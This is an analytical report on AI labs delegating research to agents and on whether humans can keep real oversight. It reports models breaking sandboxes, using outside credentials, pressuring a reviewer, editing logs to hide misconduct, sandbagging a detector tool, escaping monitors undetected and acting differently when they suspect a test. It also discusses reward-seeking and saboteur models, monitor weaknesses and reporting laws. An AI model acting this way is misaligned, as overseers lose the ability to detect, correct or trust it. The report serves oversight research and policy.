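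Apollo also worries about a sudden surge of work for reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. This is a useful warning about capacity, but it assumes that someone has to read every flag. Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times as many flags in an ordinary week, and filters discard nearly all of them. If the filters discarded the same share of the 5,000, only two or three would reach a person.

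The backlog would matter most if the company no longer trusted its filters, perhaps because the agents involved in the incident were copies of the model that did the filtering. People would then have to read the flags themselves, and at the present rate one ordinary week's flags would take them over 38 years. The company could assign more readers. Twenty people who each read 50 transcripts a day would clear 5,000 in a five-day week. Evidence that a company had trained those 20 people in advance would be reassuring.

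### Measuring oversight instead of counting it

Pistillo and colleagues propose using seeded-flaw tests to measure what reviewers catch. A company would plant flaws among its agents' work, such as code with a hidden security hole, and report the share that got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Similar tests are common in other fields. American airport security inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the examiners already know.

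An end-to-end test is important because several fairly good safeguards can be mediocre in combination. If monitoring covers 95% of agents' activity, monitors flag 90% of the flaws in that activity, and people recognise 80% of the flaws flagged to them, the company will catch only about 68% of all flaws.

Apollo has tested the AI part of this process at both companies by inserting failures into real records of agents' work. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review or the repeated AI summaries that precede it, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Reviewers' time would limit such a test, since a hundred planted flaws that all reached Anthropic's reviewers would take up two weeks of their present capacity. Reviewers who suspected a test would also probably read more carefully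 than usual.

A company also has to act on what its reviewers find. Apollo's second measure is the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, then to human review, and then to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, an agent found a covert route to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, almost 90% of the total delay. A faster monitor would have saved little time, but the delay might have been shorter if the reviewer had had the authority to stop the run at once.

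Two and a half hours could be too long to stop a fast incident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after releasing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Anthropic said in August that its reviews almost always happened within a week of the transcript. A review several days later can't stop an incident that fast, though it can help engineers prevent the next one.

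Apollo would also track the computing power that agents can allocate to experiments without asking anyone. An agent that can start its own training runs could change how later models behave, while one that only makes a single program run faster can do limited damage. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. The stronger agents reliably did better with more money. Although these budgets are tiny by an AI company's standards, the results show that agents can already turn extra resources into better models, so limiting their spending also limits what they can do.

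Finally, companies could list the decisions they will not delegate, such as whether to release a model, start a large training run or weaken the monitoring of agents, and report any case in which an agent made one anyway. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but as of November it had not said which. A list would at least let others see when a company removed something from it.

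### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed a related set of measures in March. Their framework starts from a simple difference:

*oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved*

Delegation can change both how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. Agents produce more work to check, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision, so the company needs more oversight. It may achieve less as its staff lose their detailed knowledge of the code. However, agents leave far more complete records than human researchers do, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that employees would not accept. Agents may also make fewer mistakes than people. A company could therefore delegate a great deal and still narrow the gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it achieves.

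Whether checking keeps pace with AI-written code depends partly on how researchers use the time they save. Suppose a team used to spend 30 hours a week writing code and five checking it. If agents write all the code, the team could quadruple its checking time to 20 hours. But if the agents produce ten times as much code, each line would get only 40% as much checking time as before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend recording how researchers spend their time, and consider this one of the easier measures to start with.

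Chan and colleagues also recommend recording how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions and what permissions agents have. Checking past work for errors that escaped review would take more effort but reveal more. No single measure is enough. They would be much more concerned if a company's use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its AI-generated work both rose than if only one did.

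Outsiders can currently apply little of this, because companies choose what to disclose and define their own measures. Anthropic heavily redacted even METR's assessment. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell which Google teams would use the model internally, for what purposes, or under what oversight. They also warned that over-reliance on AI could gradually weaken a company's safeguards without any AI system intending it, and that a later model could exploit the weakness.

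### The 86% trial

Reserving a decision for humans helps only if they make up their own minds. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), an Anthropic trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, AI agents advised experts on research judgement calls, each with a secret assignment to favour one option. The experts chose that option 86% of the time, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

This is the most direct evidence so far that human approval can be a formality, but the 86% is hard to interpret without knowing what the experts would have chosen alone. If the two options were equally attractive, the experts would pick the favoured one about 50 times in 100 without any influence. An agent that raised this to 86 would have changed 36 of the other 50 decisions, or 72%. If most experts already preferred the favoured option, the agent would have changed far fewer decisions.

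Following an adviser would also be reasonable when the options are about equally good, since a wrong choice would do little harm. It would be much more worrying if people accepted proposals they would have rejected after careful thought. Apollo suggests testing this by planting flawed proposals for important decisions and counting how many the responsible people override. If they overrode few, that would be strong evidence that they had kept the formal power to decide but lost the real power. Moon and Boudreaux's count of decisive coalitions would not show this change, because the humans would still have all the votes.

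### Users outside the AI companies

Ordinary firms have also begun to delegate, though it is harder to tell how far they have gone. In the survey behind Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of organisations used coding agents for production code, the code that runs their products or operations. Large companies were only slightly ahead of smaller ones, at 91% to 83%. The survey also found that 42% of organisations trusted agents to lead development work with human oversight. The 42% figure isn't comparable with the 26% at Anthropic, because the survey counts organisations, not how much work they delegate. Anthropic also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that its customers trust them.

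Records of what users do are better evidence than their employers' statements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median was around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%.

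Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so the earlier figures don't necessarily show that users become less careful with practice. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for moments when they needed to intervene, like a manager who no longer checks each of an employee's emails but still steps in when a project goes wrong.

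However, the larger share of turns that experienced users interrupt is weaker evidence of continued attention than it seems. If they let the agent work for longer at a time, they have more opportunities to interrupt each turn, so they could interrupt a larger share of turns without interrupting more often per hour. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And although an interruption shows that a user noticed something, it doesn't show how much the user missed.

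A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, so data like this are better for comparing users than for seeing whether the same person becomes less attentive. A firm could learn more about changes in attentiveness by following its own staff for a year.

In an interactive session, these users can usually see what the agent is doing and stop it. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, far too many to watch this way. Good habits among individual users are therefore only weak evidence about oversight inside the companies that build AI.

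### Earned trust or lost control

Delegation is likely to increase whether agents are earning people's trust or people are losing the ability to check them. Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both trends fit earned trust well, but another Claude model judges whether a session succeeded, partly by whether the user had to correct anything. So the success rate could also rise if users stopped noticing errors.

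An audit of accepted work could separate the two explanations. Suppose that staff once corrected 200 of every 1,000 sessions, and a careful audit found errors they had missed in another 20, so they had caught 91% of the flawed sessions. A year later they correct only 50. If the audit now finds five that they missed, they still catch 91%, and the agents have improved. If it finds 150, then 200 sessions were flawed, nearly as many as before, and staff caught only 25% of them.

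Other measures would also help distinguish earned trust from lost control, though some of the most widely quoted figures would not.

| Measure | If agents are earning trust | If people are losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI leads | Rises | Rises |
| Human corrections | Fall | Fall |
| Seeded flaws that people catch | Stay high | Fall |
| Errors in accepted work | Fall | Rise or stay high |
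| Time from flag to fix | Stays short | Lengthens |
| Flawed proposals that people override | Stay high | Fall |

The companies have mostly published figures of the kind in the first two rows. The little evidence they have released on the other rows is mixed. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so handing some review to AI could improve oversight. But one AI company has said that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Nobody knows how common this is, or whether it is becoming more common.

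Both explanations could be true. Agents might deserve more trust on routine work while people lose the knowledge they would need if something unusual happened. Pilots can rely on an autopilot for years and still need to practise landing by hand. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Apollo's list has no measure of how quickly a company could take work back from its agents. The supermarket chain with no buyers left would have scored well on how quickly it fixed flagged problems, until it needed to order by hand. An AI company could test its ability to take work back by switching off one team's agents for a week and recording which work stopped and which problems nobody could explain.

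## Whether misalignment shows itself while humans can still act

If misaligned systems look the same as useful ones until it is too late, models deliberately made misaligned should pass the tests that ordinary models pass. Models should also behave better when they detect a likely test, and any misconduct in real use should be well hidden. The view would be weaker if auditors could pick out misaligned models, or if models often misbehaved openly while people could still correct them.

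When an ordinary model passes tests for misalignment, researchers learn little about whether misalignment shows itself while humans can still act, because the model would probably pass either way. They learn more by testing models they have deliberately made misaligned, because they already know what the tests should find.

### A reward seeker that passed

In August 2026 Anthropic described Hacker-Opus, a model it had deliberately trained to seek reward. OpenAI defines *reward-seeking* as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader could be a scorer in a test or a monitor in real use. A reward seeker might want approval for its own sake, or use it to protect some other goal. Pistillo and colleagues write that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from deliberately misaligned ones such as Hacker-Opus.

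*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why that could happen. Alignment tests have graders, so a model that aims to please graders may score very well on them. It could behave quite differently where no grader is present, or where the grader no longer has any power over it. Training the model to stop misbehaving may not help much, since it could learn what the grader penalises rather than what its developers want.

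This is the most direct evidence for the view, because at least one model known to be misaligned was about as likely to pass as an ordinary one. But Anthropic made that model misaligned on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. A test that changes only what a model believes its grader wants might work better. An aligned model should behave mostly as before, while a reward seeker should change its behaviour.

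An earlier Anthropic experiment was more reassuring because standard safety tests could still detect the misalignment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. In that experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more widely. The Decoder reports that further training only partly fixed the model, which then seemed aligned in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. Asked to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the misalignment. The two experiments differ too much to show that detection is getting harder, but both show that whether a model passes depends heavily on which tests its developer chooses.

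Whether misalignment is detected may also depend on when the developer looks for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that scheming-related behaviour can increase during training and then stop being visible, so a test of the finished model might find no trace of it. Records from the middle of training could still contain a warning, but outsiders would need access to the company's training runs to see it.

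### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

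Other measurements are lower, but they count different things. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models mentioned a possible test without being asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure for private suspicion of being tested in Anthropic's main behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a stricter measure that counts a run only if the model's internal activity connects awareness of a test to something it chose to do.

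| Model | What researchers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions of a possible test | 26.5%, or 36.3% with reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | Mentions of a possible test | 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Private consideration of a possible test | about 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness that shaped a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Consideration of a possible evaluation | 96% |

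The table doesn't show a steady rise, because Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5. The 96% also includes runs in which the model may have considered the idea of a test and dismissed it. The best evidence of an increase comes from the strict measure, on which Mythos 5.2 reached 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models.

How often a model suspects a test also matters less than whether its suspicions are accurate. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests and 96% of real tasks could not tell them apart, so its test results could still be a good guide to its behaviour in real use. In Santos-Grueiro's theorem, the model's ability to distinguish tests from real use limits how much its behaviour can differ between them.

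Souly and colleagues measured how well three older models could tell evaluations from real use. They took records of their colleagues using Claude Code, ran the same kinds of task in a simulated environment, and asked each model which records came from an evaluation. The models performed close to chance, and the best chose correctly 62% of the time. But they could recognise tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview's suspicion that it was being tested likewise rose sharply in tests of high-autonomy work and of resistance to shutdown. Evaluators can apparently make ordinary work look real, but it is much harder to do this for the situations most relevant to losing control, which seldom arise in real use.

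### What a fall in misconduct means

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Taken at face value, this is a twelvefold improvement within a few months.

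The rate that testers observe depends on how often a model suspects them:

*observed rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)*

Here *s* is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test. Suppose the newer model still misbehaved in 39% of the scenarios it thought were real, but never when it suspected a test. If *s* were 92%, it would misbehave in 3.1% of all scenarios. AISI found suspicion in 96% of runs, so evaluation awareness could in principle explain the whole improvement.

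Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't fully explain the sandbox scores. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 3.3% in the sandbox, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although awareness shaped its choices less often in Anthropic's audits (36% of runs, against 43% for Mythos 5.2). If suspicion fully explained the scores, the gap between the two models would probably be larger.

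Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulation of the incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that their environment was simulated. They might therefore cause harm less often in real use than in the simulation. A model that behaves well to pass tests would cause harm more often in real use.

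XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced one of the faults behind the incidents on a held-out test. However, cheema argues that the company has published almost nothing on whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had already raised the concern that awareness might weaken the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6.

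Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in runs where it suspected a test with its behaviour in runs where it did not, but this gets harder as the model suspects tests more often. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs remain where it did not, and a true misconduct rate of 3% would produce about one case among them.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits could find a misaligned model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent ran the same kind of audit Anthropic uses before a release and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in real audits, then had two hours to decide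 which models were saboteurs.

He classified all five correctly, which would happen by guessing about one time in 32. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the view, since an auditor who wasn't told which models were misaligned could still identify them.

The automated agent did much worse alone and identified only one saboteur. It had correctly flagged most of the incriminating transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts together. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and all the others score 2. The average is 2.08, too close to 2 for anyone to notice. Bowman succeeded by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An AI company that tracked only average scores could therefore miss a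 saboteur even if its tests had already flagged the sabotage.

The audit was also easier than a real one might be, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide. All three sometimes did things that could not have been honest mistakes. In one transcript, a saboteur suspected a test and refused an unauthorised request, as an aligned model would have done. Only its written reasoning, which mentioned a hidden goal, showed that it was a saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with saboteurs that do subtler damage, conceal their aims or recognise audits.

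### Misconduct in plain view

The breakouts of 2026 are evidence about models that nobody had trained to misbehave. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. In all four incidents the models stuck to the exercise they had been given, and none tried to hide what it had done. This doesn't look much like a treacherous turn, because the models misbehaved while people could easily stop them and left a full record.

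That record gave no warning, though. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic rated it better aligned than all but two earlier Claude models, though it noted some reckless behaviour. The company now admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The failure could therefore be seen only by putting the model in such a situation, which Anthropic did by accident.

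Anthropic also misread the record at first. In July it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

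Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about an incident during AISI's own tests. In simulations of that incident, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, the attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that its targets are simulated.

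Models have also shown early signs of concealing misconduct. In the AISI incident, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*). The attempt failed because the volunteer rejected the code and general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网, though their written reasoning still showed what they were doing. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. The known attempts at concealment have been clumsy, but nobody can count any that succeeded.

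### Reading a model's internal activity

If developers could see what a model is thinking, they might not need to rely on what it does or writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool consists of two copies of the model. One turns a long list of numbers representing the model's internal state at some moment into a short description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry a good deal of information about the internal state.

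When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so, and other methods supported this finding. In a separate experiment, AI auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it. This suggests that a misaligned system can look different when examined in different ways.

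But the descriptions can be wrong. Training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the numbers, not directly for being true or easy to understand. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the July incident, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools already support some of Anthropic's production monitors but are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

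Even a fairly accurate monitor would work poorly as an alarm. Anthropic's agents produce at least 50 million transcripts a week, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise at least 50,000 false alarms a week. Internal monitoring is likely to be more useful for investigating suspicious cases than for finding rare ones on its own.

### Detection now and detection later

The evidence suggests that people can detect much of today's misalignment, because most misaligned behaviour so far has been reckless, poorly hidden or not hidden at all. That doesn't mean they will detect it in later systems, which may leave fewer traces.

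Some of those traces are already getting fainter. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that some of the properties it depends on are weakening faster than AISI anticipated. One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best result. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told that they were being monitored.

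AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The test measures what a model can do on request rather than what it would choose to do. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring remains useful, particularly against difficult plans.

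A clean audit is weaker evidence that a model is aligned when the audit is less likely to detect misalignment. Suppose that 20% of new models are misaligned and an audit catches 90% of those. A model that passes then has about a 2.4% chance of being misaligned. If the audit catches only 30%, the chance is about 15%. The developer sees the same result in both cases and might give the model the same authority.

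Developers could estimate the detection rate by planting misaligned models, as Treutlein and colleagues did, and making them harder to find each time. If auditors caught all the planted models one year and half of them the next, that would be a warning regardless of how the production models behaved or whether they were honest. Hacker-Opus is already a bad sign for standard tests, which missed it, although a fuller audit with human readers and internal monitoring might have caught it.

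### A test on deployment data

Deployment records could show whether the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real use, which laboratory tests cannot. A company could choose a form of misconduct in advance, such as an agent bypassing a restriction it has noticed, and find every time agents encountered that kind of restriction in ordinary work. It would then compare how often older and newer models bypassed it.

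Suppose an older model bypassed restrictions on 400 of a million such occasions. If a newer model did so on about 32, the improvement would match the laboratory improvement and would probably be genuine. If it did so on 380, most of the laboratory improvement would have come from the test conditions. The relative change between models would matter more than the absolute rates, because ordinary work contains fewer temptations than a test designed to produce them.

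The company would have to assign similar tasks to both models at random, because users tend to give newer models harder work. Reviewers should also judge what an agent did before reading its explanation. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Cases where the truth came out later would be some of the most useful, such as when engineers traced a fault to code that an agent had described as safe.

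Souly and colleagues' method would help connect the two kinds of data. A company could rebuild real tasks in a simulation and check whether a model behaved the same way in both. If it did, the company would have some reason to trust simulations of similar tasks that were too dangerous to try for real. Anthropic calls building alignment tests that represent real use an open research problem. Its search of 481 million transcripts shows that a company can examine records on the necessary scale, but the search covered mostly tests and training, not customers' work.

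Deployment data would still miss a system that was waiting for an opportunity nobody had yet given it. No record can show how an agent behaves with authority over a large training run if no agent has ever had that authority. As companies hand over more important decisions, their records will include situations closer to those in which such a system might act, but a failure in those situations will also be harder to reverse.

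## Whether a warning would be recognised and acted on

A company could plant misaligned models among its systems and find that its reviewers missed more of them each year. This warning would help only if it reached someone who understood and believed it, and who had the authority and time to act. The incidents of summer 2026 are a fair test of whether warnings are acted on, because companies and governments all received much the same signal within a few weeks.

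### A scale borrowed from intelligence work

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published their warning levels in February 2026, a few months before the breakouts became public. They start from seven indicators, all of them things an AI system might do. It might scheme, deceive people, manipulate vulnerable users, resist shutdown, or acquire resources, such as network access, without permission. The other two are *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues a goal that looked right only in training (like the agent that ignored the coin), and drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned after people start using it.

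The level rises as these behaviours spread from research to real use and do more harm. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of them, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 a consistent pattern, and Level 4 widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the means of control have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

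In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is whether people could, in theory, still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4. Level 3 is therefore the last level at which a warning would clearly come in time.

The scale measures how AI systems behave, so it would miss a growing dependence on systems that behave well. It would not detect a problem at the supermarket chain that had lost all its buyers as long as the chain's AI ordered sensibly, and it would also miss a misaligned system that behaved well while it waited for power.

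### Was the summer really Level 2?

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had reached real systems and that all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. The table compares the rating scheme's conditions with what happened.

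| Level | Condition | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use | Arguably met: six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across deployments | Met: unauthorised access in all three cases |
| 3 | Two or more indicators in one system | Met: two at OpenAI, three at AISI |
| 3 | Growing frequency or sophistication | Met: earlier OpenAI models gave up at the same obstacle |
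| 4 | Three or more indicators in a single case | Met at AISI |
| 4 | Strategic concealment | Probably met: an agent edited its earlier activity |
| 4 | Measurable harm | Arguable: real intrusions, but no known harm in AISI's case |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use | Not met |

Level 3 fits better than Level 2. The institute's argument about a shared indicator doesn't support the lower rating, because the scheme uses that test at Level 2 for research findings, and incidents in real use that follow the same pattern belong at Level 3. The best defence of Level 2 is that the incidents did not happen in ordinary use, since all the agents were working on tests with some safety filters switched off, though someone persuaded by that might choose Level 1 instead.

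Level 4 is harder to judge because the scheme lists several conditions but does not make clear whether meeting one is enough. If it is, the world had reached Level 4 before the scheme existed. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's database, hid the deletion and did measurable harm, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the incident to three indicators. Yet the incident was reversible, since the company recovered fairly easily. If Level 4 requires every condition, it would not apply until incidents were widespread, which could be very late.

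Counting indicators is therefore a poor way to tell whether people can still reverse what is happening. It would be better to measure that directly, for example by recording how long each incident took to contain and whether a safeguard or luck ended it. The scheme also doesn't assign anyone a task at each level, so a Level 3 rating in August would have given the same evidence a more alarming label without obliging anyone to act.

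### Who must be told, and how fast

Reporting laws do create obligations. The table shows the main ones as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 | Police or another public safety authority | 24 hours |
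| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Commission able to enforce it since August 2026 | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

It is doubtful that SB 53 covers the summer's breakouts. The law treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they hacked Hugging Face, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether breaking out of a sandbox to steal test answers counts as deception. The EU code is broader here because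 it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, which may be long after it happens. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest intrusion, so a reporting deadline of three days instead of 15 would have made little difference. Requiring developers to search their records would help more than shortening the deadline, which could even discourage them from searching, since a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report.

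California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, its emergency office must publish an annual summary that doesn't name the companies. Secrecy protects security details and makes companies more willing to report, but it could keep other developers from learning of a warning, as happened to TWA's pilots in 1974. A confidential report from OpenAI to an office in California might not have led Anthropic to search its own tests.

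Congress has not passed an equivalent law, but Pistillo and colleagues describe three bills that would give the federal government a role. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to have safety frameworks and would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy develop containment protocols.

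According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the last of these bills defines loss of control to include an AI system that behaves contrary to human instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that could cover even a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200. Officials might receive more reports under this definition than they could handle, whereas under SB 53 they might hear nothing until somebody was injured.

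### What developers need not report about delegation

None of the laws in force requires a developer to report how much of its research is led by AI, how many planted flaws its reviewers catch, or which decisions it reserves for people. The closest is SB 53, which requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. A company could probably comply without disclosing any figures on what it delegates to AI.

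Pistillo and colleagues add that the reports developers publish about their models don't fill the gap. Each report covers one model at its public release, so it doesn't show how the company organises its research or how much of that research it has handed to agents. Disclosure is also voluntary, so a company could stop publishing a figure that became embarrassing.

California may change this. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations the state released in November for strengthening its AI laws. Under these recommendations, the state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment, and companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.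 The recommendations also call for transparency into automated AI research and for the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

Transparency into automated research would be the most useful addition for anyone worried about delegation, but its value would depend on what companies had to measure. California would learn much more from tests of whether human reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws than from the share of code that AI writes. A cap would also need a good measure, because a company near the limit could easily dispute an estimate as uncertain as METR's.

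These are still only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even if he does, companies would presumably need time to comply.

### The response to the summer of 2026

People recognised fairly quickly that something had gone wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By 6 August, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a House subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. OpenAI had also brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. METR stressed that its review would be brief and would answer specific questions, not investigate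 the root cause.

Formal action took much longer. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules, and its AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had already received documents the companies volunteered, but found them insufficient. In December, a Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations might open that month or slip to January.

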